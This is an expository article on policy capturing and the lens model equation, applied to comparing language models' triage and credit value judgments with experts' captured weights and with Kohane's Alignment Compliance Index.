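# Policy Capturing for Language Models: Recovering the Weights Behind Value Judgments and Comparing Them with an Expert's

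## What policy capturing is and what an agreement score leaves out

Policy capturing is a statistical method for estimating how much weight a decision maker gives to each feature of a case. A researcher collects many decisions, fits an equation that predicts them from the features, and takes its coefficients as the weights. Psychologists developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly by studying clinicians. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) later presented it to physicians under that name, as a way to model which clinical and social facts drive a doctor's decisions. Researchers now apply it to large language models to estimate which values their decisions favour.

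Suppose a clinic has one free appointment and two patients who want it. Patient A scores 8 out of 10 for urgency and 4 out of 10 for expected benefit, and has about 10 years of life left. Patient B scores 5 for urgency and 6 for expected benefit, and has about 30 years left. Urgency, expected benefit and remaining life years are the *attributes* of the case; psychologists call them *cues*. The clinician or language model that decides is the *judge*, and the judge's *policy* is the rule that turns attributes into a decision.

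The simplest policy is a weighted sum. Suppose a clinician gives a weight of 3 to each point of urgency, and a weight of 1 to each point of benefit and each decade of remaining life. Patient A is ahead of patient B by 3 points of urgency but behind by 2 points of benefit and 2 decades. The weighted difference is 9 − 2 − 2 = 5, so the clinician chooses A. A second judge, who gives urgency a weight of 1 and remaining life a weight of 3, gets 3 − 2 − 6 = −5 and chooses B. But if one patient is more urgent, would benefit more and has longer to live, both judges will choose that patient, as will anyone whose weights are all positive.

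Many judgment tasks also have a *criterion*, a true value that the judge is trying to estimate, such as a later test result. Triage has none, because nothing that happens afterwards will show that A should have gone first. A study of triage therefore has to compare the judge with another judge.

### The lens model

The method is based on a diagram by Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist who worked mainly on perception. People cannot observe distance, intelligence or illness directly, so they infer them from cues, each of which is only partly reliable. Brunswik drew the cues as a column in the middle, with the hidden property on one side and the judgment on the other. Lines fan out from the property to the cues and converge again on the judgment, as light does through a lens. The lines on the property's side represent how closely each cue correlates with the property, and those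 on the judgment's side represent how heavily the judge relies on each cue. Judgments are more accurate when the judge's reliance on the cues better matches how closely they correlate with the property.

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, applied the lens model, which came from perception research, to clinical judgment. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe the two studies by his students on which he based his 1955 paper. In one of them, ten clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The estimates had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' tested IQs. Research on clinical judgment had usually reported only a figure like that. Hammond's group also fitted one regression equation to the tested IQs and a separate one to each clinician's estimates,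 using the same four inkblot cues in all of them. The equations showed that some clinicians relied on cues that had no validity and others neglected valid ones. The clinicians' equations also predicted new cases well. When the group fitted a clinician's equation on 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other 39, the median correlation was 0.85.

The other study is closer to triage. Clinicians judged from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. Hammond had no measure of the outcome, so he compared a medical doctor's equation with a psychologist's. In 1964 his group added the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts, chiefly how well the judge's weights match those that predict the outcome and how consistently the judge applies them.

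### Hoffman's warning

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set the criterion aside and asked how well an equation could reproduce the judge. He insisted on a controlled setting: the judge sees the same list of variables for every case, each expressed as a number or a category, and nothing else. The basic equation is then

$$J = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2 + \dots + w_kX_k$$

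where *J* is the judgment, the *X*s are the attributes and the *w*s are the weights that best predict the judgments. Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The fitted sum correlated 0.95 with the ratings of one and 0.83 with those of the other.

Hoffman warned against concluding from figures like these that the judge is adding things up. For positive scores, *X* + *Y* always equals the square root of *X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*, so an equation that adds two scores and one that squares them, multiplies them and takes a root will predict every judgment equally well. No number of judgments can show which procedure the judge used. Hoffman called fitted equations "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so the same chemical formula is correct for either, but their crystals differ in structure, and mineralogists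 call one a paramorph of the other. Similarly, a fitted equation can describe the judgments accurately without showing the process that produced them.

In one of Hoffman's cases, a counselling psychologist rated people's sociability from personality test profiles and explained at length that certain pairs of scales counted only when both were extreme. Hoffman reports that an equation with these interactions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the same scales correlated 0.91. He suspected that people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That may be true, but by his own argument the comparison cannot show how the psychologist made the ratings, because a weighted sum can closely match the results of a rule with such interactions over ordinary cases.

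Hammond's group was less careful for a while. In 1964 they wrote that clinicians' inferences were nearly identical with multiple regression "both in function and in content". Three decades later, as Dhami and Mumpower recount, Hammond counted his overemphasis on regression among his mistakes, because the lens model doesn't require regression. Simple rules were by then a serious alternative, and researchers have since used them to fit human decisions, including British bail decisions. Under these rules, a single cue can determine the decision.

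The same limit applies when the judge is a language model. Captured weights describe how its choices vary with the attributes, but they don't describe the computation inside the network.

### Kohane's triage study

In July 2024 Isaac Kohane, a physician and biomedical informatician at Harvard Medical School, compared three language models' decisions on this kind of choice with his own. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) opens with two candidates for a single 30-minute slot, a 58-year-old man with osteoporosis and high cholesterol and a 72-year-old man with diabetes. GPT-4o generated 1,800 short patient descriptions, from which Kohane drew 200 pairs at random. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each went through the 200 pairs three times, and Kohane's own judgments were the standard. He did not think one physician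 was enough in general, and *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect such decisions from professionals and lay people.

Kohane measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa over the three runs was 0.17 for both GPT-4o and Claude and 0.23 for Gemini. If the two positions in a pair win about equally often, a kappa of 0.2 means the judges agree on 60 pairs in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Agreement was higher on pairs that a human annotator had marked as easy (0.22 to 0.34) than on those marked as hard (0.01 to 0.11).

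He then gave the models 100 further pairs with the expert's choices as worked examples and ran the 200 pairs again. GPT-4o rose to 0.26, while Gemini fell to 0.14 and Claude to 0.05. These shifts are about as large as the standard deviations across runs (0.07 to 0.17), so no single shift is strong evidence that the examples had an effect.

Two language models can have the same agreement score but different priorities. Suppose each matches the clinician on 60 pairs in 100, a kappa of 0.2. The first consistently puts heavy weight on remaining life years instead of urgency. The second has the same weights as the clinician but departs from them at random on 40 pairs in 100. Showing both models the same pairs again would distinguish them, because the first would repeat every answer while the second would repeat its answer on only 52 pairs in 100 (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

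Kohane's models looked more like the erratic judge. The average kappa between two runs of the same model was 0.26 for Gemini, 0.09 for Claude and −0.14 for GPT-4o, whose runs matched one another slightly less often than chance. The models could still hold different priorities, because a judge can be erratic and also have the wrong weights. The split between easy and hard pairs doesn't help separate the two problems, since either a small difference in weights or a little noise will flip the choice on a close call.

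The procedure may have caused some of the instability. Kohane used the public chat interfaces and gave each model the whole file of 200 pairs in one prompt. If a model's list of answers slipped by a row partway down, the data would look the same as if the model had changed its judgments.

### The Alignment Compliance Index

To summarise how a model responds to an attempt at alignment, Kohane proposed the Alignment Compliance Index (ACI):

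$$\text{ACI} = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) + \lambda\,(P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}})$$

*C* is the average kappa between the model's runs and the expert. *P* is the average kappa between pairs of the model's runs. The factor λ sets how much consistency counts relative to agreement, and Kohane set it to 1. With kappa as the measure, the index can range from −4 to 4.

The index therefore adds a change in agreement with the expert to a change in the model's agreement with itself. Six of Kohane's twelve comparisons show how little we can learn about either change from their sum. Four use the 200 pairs of the main experiment, three with worked examples and one with an instruction instead. The other two use a smaller test of 20 pairs, where the patients belonged to groups of clearly different severity.

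| Model and intervention | C before | C after | P before | P after | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, worked examples | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced, worked examples | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked examples | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-4o, told to go by life years gained | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 pairs, severity standard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
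| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 pairs, eye-pain standard | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Kohane, the clinician, told GPT-4o to choose the patient who stood to gain more quality-adjusted life years, meaning years of life discounted for poor health. Its three runs then became identical, but its agreement with him fell by almost half, to 0.09. In this one case the low agreement must come from a different policy, because the model made the same choices every time. Yet its compliance score was 1.07, the best in the study.

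An ACI of zero is also hard to interpret. Claude scored zero on the 20 pairs when it matched the standard perfectly. Kohane then changed the standard so that every patient with eye pain went first. Claude remained perfectly consistent, but its agreement fell to 0.31, worked examples did not change that, and Claude scored zero again. Changing λ would not fix this, since it only adjusts the relative weights of the two quantities.

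### Steadier models, different weights

Models have largely stopped giving the erratic answers seen in 2024, at least when they are given one case at a time. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, including Kohane, put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 newer models, ten times each. Eleven models gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the cases. The 25 physicians who answered the same dilemmas were much more divided among themselves. On 24 of the 50, neither option was chosen by more than 70 percent of them. The models still did not share a common policy. When the researchers fitted value weights to the choices, four models were further from the pooled physicians than 95 percent of individual physicians were. All four gave patient autonomy between 6 and 13 percent of the total weight, compared with 44 percent for the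 physicians.

Models with similar scores can also have very different policies. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) had five language models judge loan applicants. On a balanced set of 600, all five were right between 44 and 54 percent of the time, but DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 percent of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee that a model weighs the evidence as an expert would. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) found that newer models ranked glucose records much as an expert-derived risk index does, but in some comparisons weighed mildly low against mildly high blood sugar differently from the index.

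So anyone interpreting a low agreement score needs to know whether the model has a different policy from the expert's or applies the right one inconsistently. Researchers have faced the same problem with human judges in sixty years of studies of clinicians. Dhami and Mumpower summarise the findings as showing that a weighted sum usually predicts a judge well, that the fitted equations contain about three cues on average, and that repeated judgments of the same case correlate only moderately. How much of this should we expect from a language model?

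## The lens model equation with an expert as the standard

Researchers can use the lens model equation from Hammond's group to separate how different weights and inconsistency each affect agreement. They still use the form that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964. *Flesh on the bones* (Kaufmann, 2009), a dissertation that pools lens model studies, reports that Tucker simplified the formula by adding one term, *G*, for how well the two sides of the lens match.

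The equation needs numerical judgments, so suppose the clinician and a language model both score many patient pairs, from −10 if patient B should clearly get the appointment to +10 if patient A clearly should. The attributes of a pair are the differences between the two patients in urgency, expected benefit and remaining life years. Agreement, written *r*ₐ, is the correlation between the two judges' scores.

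### Deriving the equation

Rescaling each judge's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 doesn't change the correlation, and it makes *r*ₐ equal to the average, over all pairs, of the expert's score times the model's score.

Then fit one least-squares regression to the expert's scores and another to the model's, with the same attributes in both. Least squares picks the weights that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Each score splits into a predicted part, *Ŷ*, and a residual, *e*, which the regression leaves unexplained:

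$$Y_E = \hat Y_E + e_E, \qquad Y_M = \hat Y_M + e_M$$

Multiply the two together and average over the pairs (the bars stand for averages), and four terms come out:

$$r_a = \overline{\hat Y_E \hat Y_M} + \overline{\hat Y_E\, e_M} + \overline{e_E \hat Y_M} + \overline{e_E\, e_M}$$

The two middle terms are zero. If the model's residuals still rose with urgency, a larger weight on urgency would have predicted its scores better, and least squares would have chosen that weight. So the residuals can't correlate with urgency or, by the same argument, with any other attribute. The expert's predicted score is a weighted sum of those attributes, so it can't correlate with the model's residuals either. The same argument applies with the judges swapped. Lecture notes from Lancaster University prove this in matrix form and check it on a regression of brain weight on body weight, where the correlation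 between the residuals and the predictor is −1.69 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is zero apart from rounding.

The average product of two variables with mean zero is their correlation times their two standard deviations. The expert's scores have a variance of 1, which the regression divides into *R*_E² for the predicted part and 1 − *R*_E² for the residual, where *R*_E is the correlation between the expert's scores and the predictions. The standard deviations are therefore *R*_E and √(1 − *R*_E²), and the model's are *R*_M and √(1 − *R*_M²). Substituting them into the two remaining terms gives Tucker's equation:

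$$r_a = G\,R_E\,R_M + C\sqrt{1-R_E^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_M^2}$$

| Term | Correlation between | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | the expert's scores and the model's scores | agreement |
| *G* | the predictions of the two regressions | how similar the two linear policies are on these cases |
| *R*_E | the expert's scores and the predictions of the expert's regression | how well a weighted sum predicts the expert |
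| *R*_M | the model's scores and the predictions of the model's regression | how well a weighted sum predicts the model |
| *C* | the two sets of residuals | agreement that neither weighted sum accounts for |

Four invented pairs with a single attribute, urgency, are enough to check the arithmetic. The scores already have a mean of zero, and both regressions happen to give urgency a weight of 2.

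| Urgency difference | Expert's score | Predicted | Residual | Model's score | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The products of the two judges' scores add up to 20, of which the products of the predictions contribute 16 and those of the residuals 4. Multiplying the expert's predictions by the model's residuals gives 0, 0, −4 and 4, which add up to 0, as does the other cross term. *G* is 1, *R*_E is 0.89, *R*_M is 0.82 and *C* is 0.71, so the equation gives 0.73 + 0.18 = 0.91, which matches the correlation computed directly from the scores.

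The equation holds for any two sets of scores, regardless of how either judge thinks, provided that both regressions use least squares, the same cases and the same attributes. If the clinician's regression included an attribute that the model's left out, the middle terms could be nonzero. Stewart (1976), in *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation*, extended the equation to judges who rely on different cues. The equation is also no longer exact when the judgments are either-or choices fitted with logistic regression, the usual method for pairwise data.

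Because every term is a correlation, the equation ignores differences in average level, as Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) point out in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*. If a model shifted every score two points in favour of the first-listed patient, its measured agreement with the clinician would not change.

### Putting a person in the place of the outcome

The equation originally compared a judge with the truth. In Hammond's Rorschach study, the term in *R*_E's position was the correlation between the patients' tested IQs and the best prediction from the inkblot cues. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, call the equation a diagnostic tool because some of its components belong to the task and others to the judge. A clinician could improve the judge's components but not how well inkblots predict IQ.

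Some work on language models still uses this original form. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied the lens model to judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a text, a question with a known answer. Triage has no such answer, so the clinician's scores have to take the place of the outcome.

The algebra stays the same, but two terms change their meaning. *R*_E now measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the clinician's scores. It falls if those scores vary at random or if the clinician reasons in a systematic way that a weighted sum can't capture. *G*, which used to measure how well a judge's policy fitted the world, now measures how closely the model's policy follows the clinician's, which may itself be wrong.

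*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists medical studies that used either an expert's judgment or the actual outcome as the standard. In one, 13 physicians judged the severity of heart failure in 30 patient profiles, and their judgments correlated 0.62 with those of a single physician. In another, 40 general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and their decisions correlated 0.53 with those of an expert on the guidelines. In a third, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings correlated −0.001 with how long the patients lived. The tasks are too different to compare these figures directly, but the three pathologists' ratings might have correlated reasonably well with those of a fourth pathologist.

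An expert's policy can also be one that models should not copy. Weller and Barkett treated the ratings in their German credit data as a bank's past decisions and estimated the bank's weights from them. On their measure of relative weight, the bank gave 0.16 to personal status and sex and 0.13 to being a foreign worker, compared with 0.17 to length of employment. The language models relied less than the bank on both protected attributes, so bringing them closer to the bank's policy would have increased that reliance.

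### Two models with the same agreement score

Suppose that *R*_E is 0.80, that *C* is zero, and that two language models score the same pairs as the clinician. The steady model is very predictable but has different weights from the clinician, with a *G* of 0.70 and an *R*_M of 0.95. The erratic model has nearly the clinician's weights but applies them unreliably, with a *G* of 0.95 and an *R*_M of 0.70. Their agreement with the clinician is

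$$0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.53 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.53$$

A *G* of 0.70 is not close to agreement. When the attributes are uncorrelated and vary equally, *G* is the sum of the products of the two judges' weights on each attribute, divided by the product of the lengths of the two lists of weights (a list's length is the square root of its sum of squares). The two judges in the opening example chose different patients, yet their weights of 3, 1 and 1 and of 1, 1 and 3 for urgency, benefit and remaining life give a *G* of 7/11, or 0.64. A judge with weights of 3, 2 and 2, who has the clinician's order of priorities but gives more weight to benefit and remaining life, has a *G* of 0.95 with the clinician. Correlations among the attributes would change all these values even if the weights stayed the same.

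The two models need opposite repairs:

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| *R*_M | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Agreement now | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Agreement with the expert's exact weights | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Agreement with its own weights, applied perfectly | 0.56 | 0.76 |

A developer who saw only the 0.53 might work hard to teach the erratic model a set of weights it already has, and gain only three points.

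Weller and Barkett's credit models look like the steady model. They matched the bank on only about half of the applicants, but a regression on the applicants' attributes predicted the models' own decisions very well, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.94. (The AUC is the chance that the regression ranks a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Weller and Barkett compared weights with the same calculation as in the triage example and found that the models' similarity to the bank ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. They used logistic regression, so the AUC and the similarity are only analogues of *R*_M and *G*. Even so, the models were almost certainly applying their own policies fairly predictably.

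Inconsistency can only shrink agreement towards zero, because *R*_E and *R*_M can't be negative. If a model's judgments reliably run opposite to the expert's, either *G* or *C* must therefore be negative. Weller and Barkett also compared ten models with 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. The similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini down to −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano. Laubrock found something similar where the truth was known. GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings for German chat messages written by students or AI ordered the two kinds the wrong way round, with an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34. Laubrock argues that a general tendency to answer "human" couldn't have produced that order, because it would shift the ratings of all messages alike.

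### The ceiling set by the expert

If a model copied the clinician's linear policy exactly and without error, *G* and *R*_M would both be 1, and the second half of the equation would disappear because the model would have no residuals. Agreement would then equal *R*_E, which is 0.80 in the example. Researchers should therefore compare each model's agreement of 0.53 with 0.80, not with 1. When *C* is zero, dividing agreement by *R*_E removes the part of the shortfall that comes from the clinician and leaves *G* × *R*_M, which is 0.67 for both models.

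A model can beat this ceiling only by sharing some of what the clinician's weighted sum misses. With *G* at 1 and the most favourable value of *R*_M, the highest possible agreement is

$$\sqrt{R_E^2 + C^2\,(1-R_E^2)}$$

If *C* is 0.30, this raises the ceiling only from 0.80 to 0.82. How much higher agreement could go depends on why the clinician departs from the weighted sum. No model can predict random departures, but a model could follow the same rule as the clinician if, for example, the clinician discounts benefit whenever a patient is very urgent. We can't tell from *R*_E alone which kind of departure it is.

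The ceiling can be low for real experts. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1976 study of 16 insurance managers who judged job candidates from 66 cues. Equations fitted to the managers' judgments correlated between 0.45 and 0.70 with their judgments on held-out cases, so a perfect copy of the least predictable manager's linear policy would correlate with that manager's judgments at only 0.45. The correlation for the managers' average judgment was 0.74, higher than for any one manager. In the credit study, the regression fitted to the bank's decisions predicted 71.5 percent of them correctly, so that is the score to compare with the models' 44 to 54 percent.

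Testing on new cases matters because a regression fits the data used to estimate it better than it fits new data. The antidepressant study gave its general practitioners 20 cases with eight cues. Someone who answered those cases at random would have an average *R*² of 0.42, because eight adjustable weights can fit much of the variation in any 20 scores. Tucker's equation would still hold exactly, but its *R* would overstate how well the cues predict the judge's answers.

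### Typical values for human judges

The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 works from 1954 to 2006, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. The published version (2008) covers 249 environments from 86 papers. Kaufmann quotes the published version's averages for tasks in which the judges had no opportunity to learn. A language model that gets a batch of cases and no feedback is in the same position.

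| Average | All tasks, working paper | Tasks without learning, working paper | Tasks without learning, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| *G* | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| *R* of the judge | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| *R* of the outcome | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| *C* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The median *G* is 0.91, but a minority of tasks with poor matching pulls the average down. Judges also matched the outcome less well in complicated tasks, where average *G* was 0.71 with more than three cues, compared with 0.88 with two or three. Across the 259 environments, accuracy correlated 0.77 with *G*, 0.52 with the judges' linear consistency and 0.40 with the predictability of the outcome. Poor judgments therefore came more often from wrong weights than from inconsistency, although these correlations are between group averages and are weak evidence about individuals.

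The low average for *C* is the usual reason given for dropping the second half of the equation, but it is a better reason in some settings than in others. Many of the experiments used artificial tasks in which *C* was bound to be near zero, and where papers didn't report it, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed that it was. *C* averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges, compared with 0.03 for novices. It was also higher when judges had to work out the cues for themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them as values (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth attribute this to those judges using information missing from the researchers' equations. An expert reading free-text patient descriptions, as in Kohane's study, also has to work out the cues, as does the language model, so both may respond to a detail that nobody coded as an attribute.

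These averages come from comparing judges with real outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that used another person's judgments as the standard, so their 0.55 isn't a benchmark for agreement with an expert. Their figure for linear consistency does give a rough idea of how much agreement to expect. Two judges who each have an *R* of 0.80 and share the same linear policy will correlate only 0.64 if *C* is zero.

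### When two people disagree

The studies they left out go back to Hammond, who proposed in 1965 that two people can be in conflict simply because they think about a problem differently, even when neither has anything to gain from the dispute. Dhami and Olsson (2008) review how the idea developed in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*. They write Tucker's equation with a second person in place of the outcome, which is the same substitution as using an expert as the standard. Two people with the same policy can still disagree if they apply it inconsistently, which the literature calls false disagreement. In false agreement, inconsistency hides a real difference in policy.

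In Hammond's standard experiment, two people first trained on different versions of a task, so each learned to rely on different cues. The experimenter then brought them together without telling them about the difference. For every case, each person announced a judgment, the two discussed the case until they could accept a joint answer, and each then privately wrote down a revised judgment. If the task had a correct answer, they learned it at the end of the trial.

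The psychologist Berndt Brehmer ran a long series of these experiments and reviewed the field in 1976. The pairs did move towards a common policy, but they went on disagreeing nearly as much as before, because their consistency fell as their policies converged. In an invented example, two people start with a *G* of 0.40 and an *R* of 0.90 each, so their agreement is 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.32. If *G* then rises to 0.90 but each person's *R* drops to 0.60, their agreement is still 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.32. Brehmer explained the drop in consistency by proposing that people abandon an old policy faster than they take up a new one, so for a while they have no firm policy.

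When participants received no feedback about the correct answer, they sometimes compromised, which reduced the conflict. Pairs agreed less on tasks where the cues predicted the outcome poorly, again because they applied their policies less consistently, rather than because the policies differed more. A critic had warned in 1969 that differences created by a few hours of training might not behave like differences people already had. Brehmer replied that many of the laboratory findings had also appeared in real disputes.

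One of those disputes was a bitter three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971. Union and management negotiators later agreed to re-enact the bargaining for a study by Balke, Hammond and Meyer, which Doherty and colleagues recount. The contract had four open issues with five options each, making 625 possible contracts, and the negotiators rated 25 of them, chosen at random. They also estimated how much weight a negotiator on the other side put on each issue. These estimates were poor, although the negotiators had known one another for years and were confident in them.

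Brehmer thought inconsistency made such misunderstandings worse. Someone who can't find a systematic policy behind an opponent's choices tends to look for a hidden motive. People who study a language model's value judgments could easily make the same mistake and read a hidden priority into noise.

The experiments also show a problem with judging an intervention by agreement alone. If worked examples moved a language model's weights towards the clinician's but temporarily made the model less consistent, agreement might not change. If the inconsistency showed up when the cases were repeated, Kohane's Alignment Compliance Index would give the model a negative score even though its policy had moved closer to the clinician's.

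## Choosing whose judgments the model is compared with

Tucker's equation can be used with any standard, good or bad. A *G* of 0.70 could come from comparing a language model with a clinician, a guideline or a record of who survived, and the right response would differ in each case. Researchers have five main kinds of standard to choose from.

| Standard | What a low *G* means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
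| One clinician | The model's weights differ from this person's | Colleagues may have quite different weights |
| A panel | The model's weights differ from the panel's average | Perhaps nobody on the panel has the average weights |
| A guideline | The model departs from written advice, as somebody applied it to the cases | The advice may leave out things that matter |
| A formula derived from experts | The model departs from a summary of those experts' judgments | A single set of weights hides how far the experts disagreed |
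| The outcome | The model misjudges what the attributes predict | Questions of priority have no outcome |

An outcome could show which patient would have gained more from the appointment, but not how many points of benefit should outweigh a point of urgency.

### One physician

Laduca, Engel and Chovan (1988), in *An Exploratory Study of Physicians' Clinical Judgment*, ran the heart failure study in which 13 physicians' agreement with a single physician was 0.62. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, later calculated that agreement would rise by 0.08, to 0.70, if each of the 13 applied his or her own linear policy with perfect consistency. That 0.70 is *G* × *R*_E, so the remaining shortfall from perfect agreement still combines the effect of different weights with that of the single physician's own departures from a weighted sum.

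The physician used as the standard would probably have given somewhat different answers on a second day, too. Based on retest studies, Kaufmann and colleagues assume that a doctor's two sets of judgments on the same cases correlate at 0.73. Compared with that, 0.62 is fairly good agreement.

The choice of physician can also change the ceiling considerably. Kirwan, Currey and Brooks (1985), in *Measuring physicians' judgment*, fitted a regression to the judgments of each of 34 Australian rheumatologists who had assessed the progress of 50 patients. The regressions explained between 45 and 94 percent of the variance, so *R*_E ranged from 0.67 to 0.97. If *C* is zero and the language model is perfectly consistent, an exact copy of the least predictable doctor's weights would score only 0.67, while a model with a *G* of 0.75 would score 0.73 against the most predictable doctor.

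### How far specialists differ

Much of the best evidence on differences between experts comes from rheumatology. Rheumatologists often work from numbers, so a page of test results is close to what they see in the clinic. In a typical case reported by Kirwan and colleagues, a doctor scored real patients and then, some weeks later, scored the same data on paper. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.9.

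In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. III. British rheumatologists' judgments*, Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues sent 50 such paper patients to a random sample of 48 rheumatologists, 15 percent of those in Britain, and asked how much each patient had improved or deteriorated. Some doctors judged the same case differently when it came up twice. But the doctors disagreed with one another more than they would have if they had been applying similar policies inconsistently, so their policies must have differed too.

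In another study, 56 senior rheumatologists decided whether each of 50 patients had changed by a clinically important amount. The kappa for agreement among them was 0.3, and some doctors rated patients much better whom others rated much worse. Kohane's language models agreed with him at kappas of 0.17 to 0.23. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a second physician might not have agreed with Kohane much more than the models did.

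Doctors who work side by side can differ just as much. Kirwan and colleagues describe two rheumatologists in one department who shared the care of the same patients. One put heavy weight on the patient's own overall assessment, and the other ignored it. Both were consistent, though. According to *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II. Judging 'current disease activity'*, models with only three clinical variables explained over 94 percent of the variance in their judgments.

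The fullest source of actual weights is *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, by Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018). They posted 28 Irish general practitioners a booklet describing 34 versions of "James", a 45-year-old factory worker with chronic back pain. The versions differed only in five scores from 1 to 100, for mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. The doctors rated each version from 1 to 6, once for how severe the case was now and once for the risk of future disability.

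For current severity, the weight on pain ranged from 3 to 98 percent of the total, and the weight on mobility from 0 to 90 percent. Three of the doctors had these weights:

| Doctor | Mobility | Self-esteem | Sleep | Motivation | Pain now | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0.82 |
| Third | 46 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 47 | 0.80 |

If the five cues were uncorrelated across the booklet, the first two doctors would have a *G* of 0.04. Each doctor's judgments are very predictable, yet the two would hardly agree. Sampling error can't account for a gap this large, because with 34 cases, five uncorrelated cues and an *R*² of 0.8, a standardised weight has a standard error of about 0.08.

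The same doctors also changed their weights when the question changed. None of them gave motivation the largest weight when judging current severity, but 39 percent did when judging future disability. One clinician's weights could likewise differ between "Who is sicker?" and "Who should get the appointment?", so anyone who collects expert judgments as a standard for a language model should ask the experts and the model exactly the same question.

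### Guidelines and formulas

Somebody still has to apply a guideline to the cases, so using one may not avoid the problem of personal differences. Smith, Gilhooly and Walker (2003) relied on a guideline expert in *Factors influencing prescribing decisions in the treatment of depression*, and the Scottish general practitioners' agreement with that expert was 0.53.

The guideline gave more weight to how long the symptoms had lasted than the doctors did. The doctors also considered suicidal thoughts, disturbed sleep and the patient's treatment preference, and they prescribed more often than the guideline recommended. These differences may not all be errors. A doctor may be right to depart from the guideline because of what the patient wants, and the same may be true of a language model.

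Inconsistency doesn't seem to have been the main reason the doctors disagreed with the guideline expert. By Kaufmann and Wittmann's calculation, replacing each doctor with a linear model of that doctor's judgments would have lowered agreement by 0.05. That can happen only if *C* is positive, so the doctors' judgments and the expert's had something in common that the weighted sums didn't capture. With only 20 cases and eight cues, some of that overlap could be chance.

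Written criteria can also differ from what most practitioners do. Kirwan and colleagues describe a comparison of the entry criteria of published trials on bacterial ear infections with the captured policies of 27 general practitioners. Half of the doctors would have rejected the diagnosis in most of the patients the trials would have admitted.

A formula derived from experts, such as the glucose risk index in the study by Chandak, Healey and colleagues, has the practical advantage of giving the same answer to the same case every time, so the standard adds no noise. If the formula is a weighted sum of the coded attributes, *R*_E is 1 and the ceiling disappears. The formula also leaves out the experts' disagreements, because its designers had to settle on one set of weights.

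### Outcomes

A researcher can say that a weight is wrong when there is an outcome to check it against. Brehaut, Poses and colleagues (2007), in *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, give the example of a cracking sound at the moment of an ankle injury. The sound is unrelated to whether the ankle is broken, but many inexperienced emergency physicians say they consider it.

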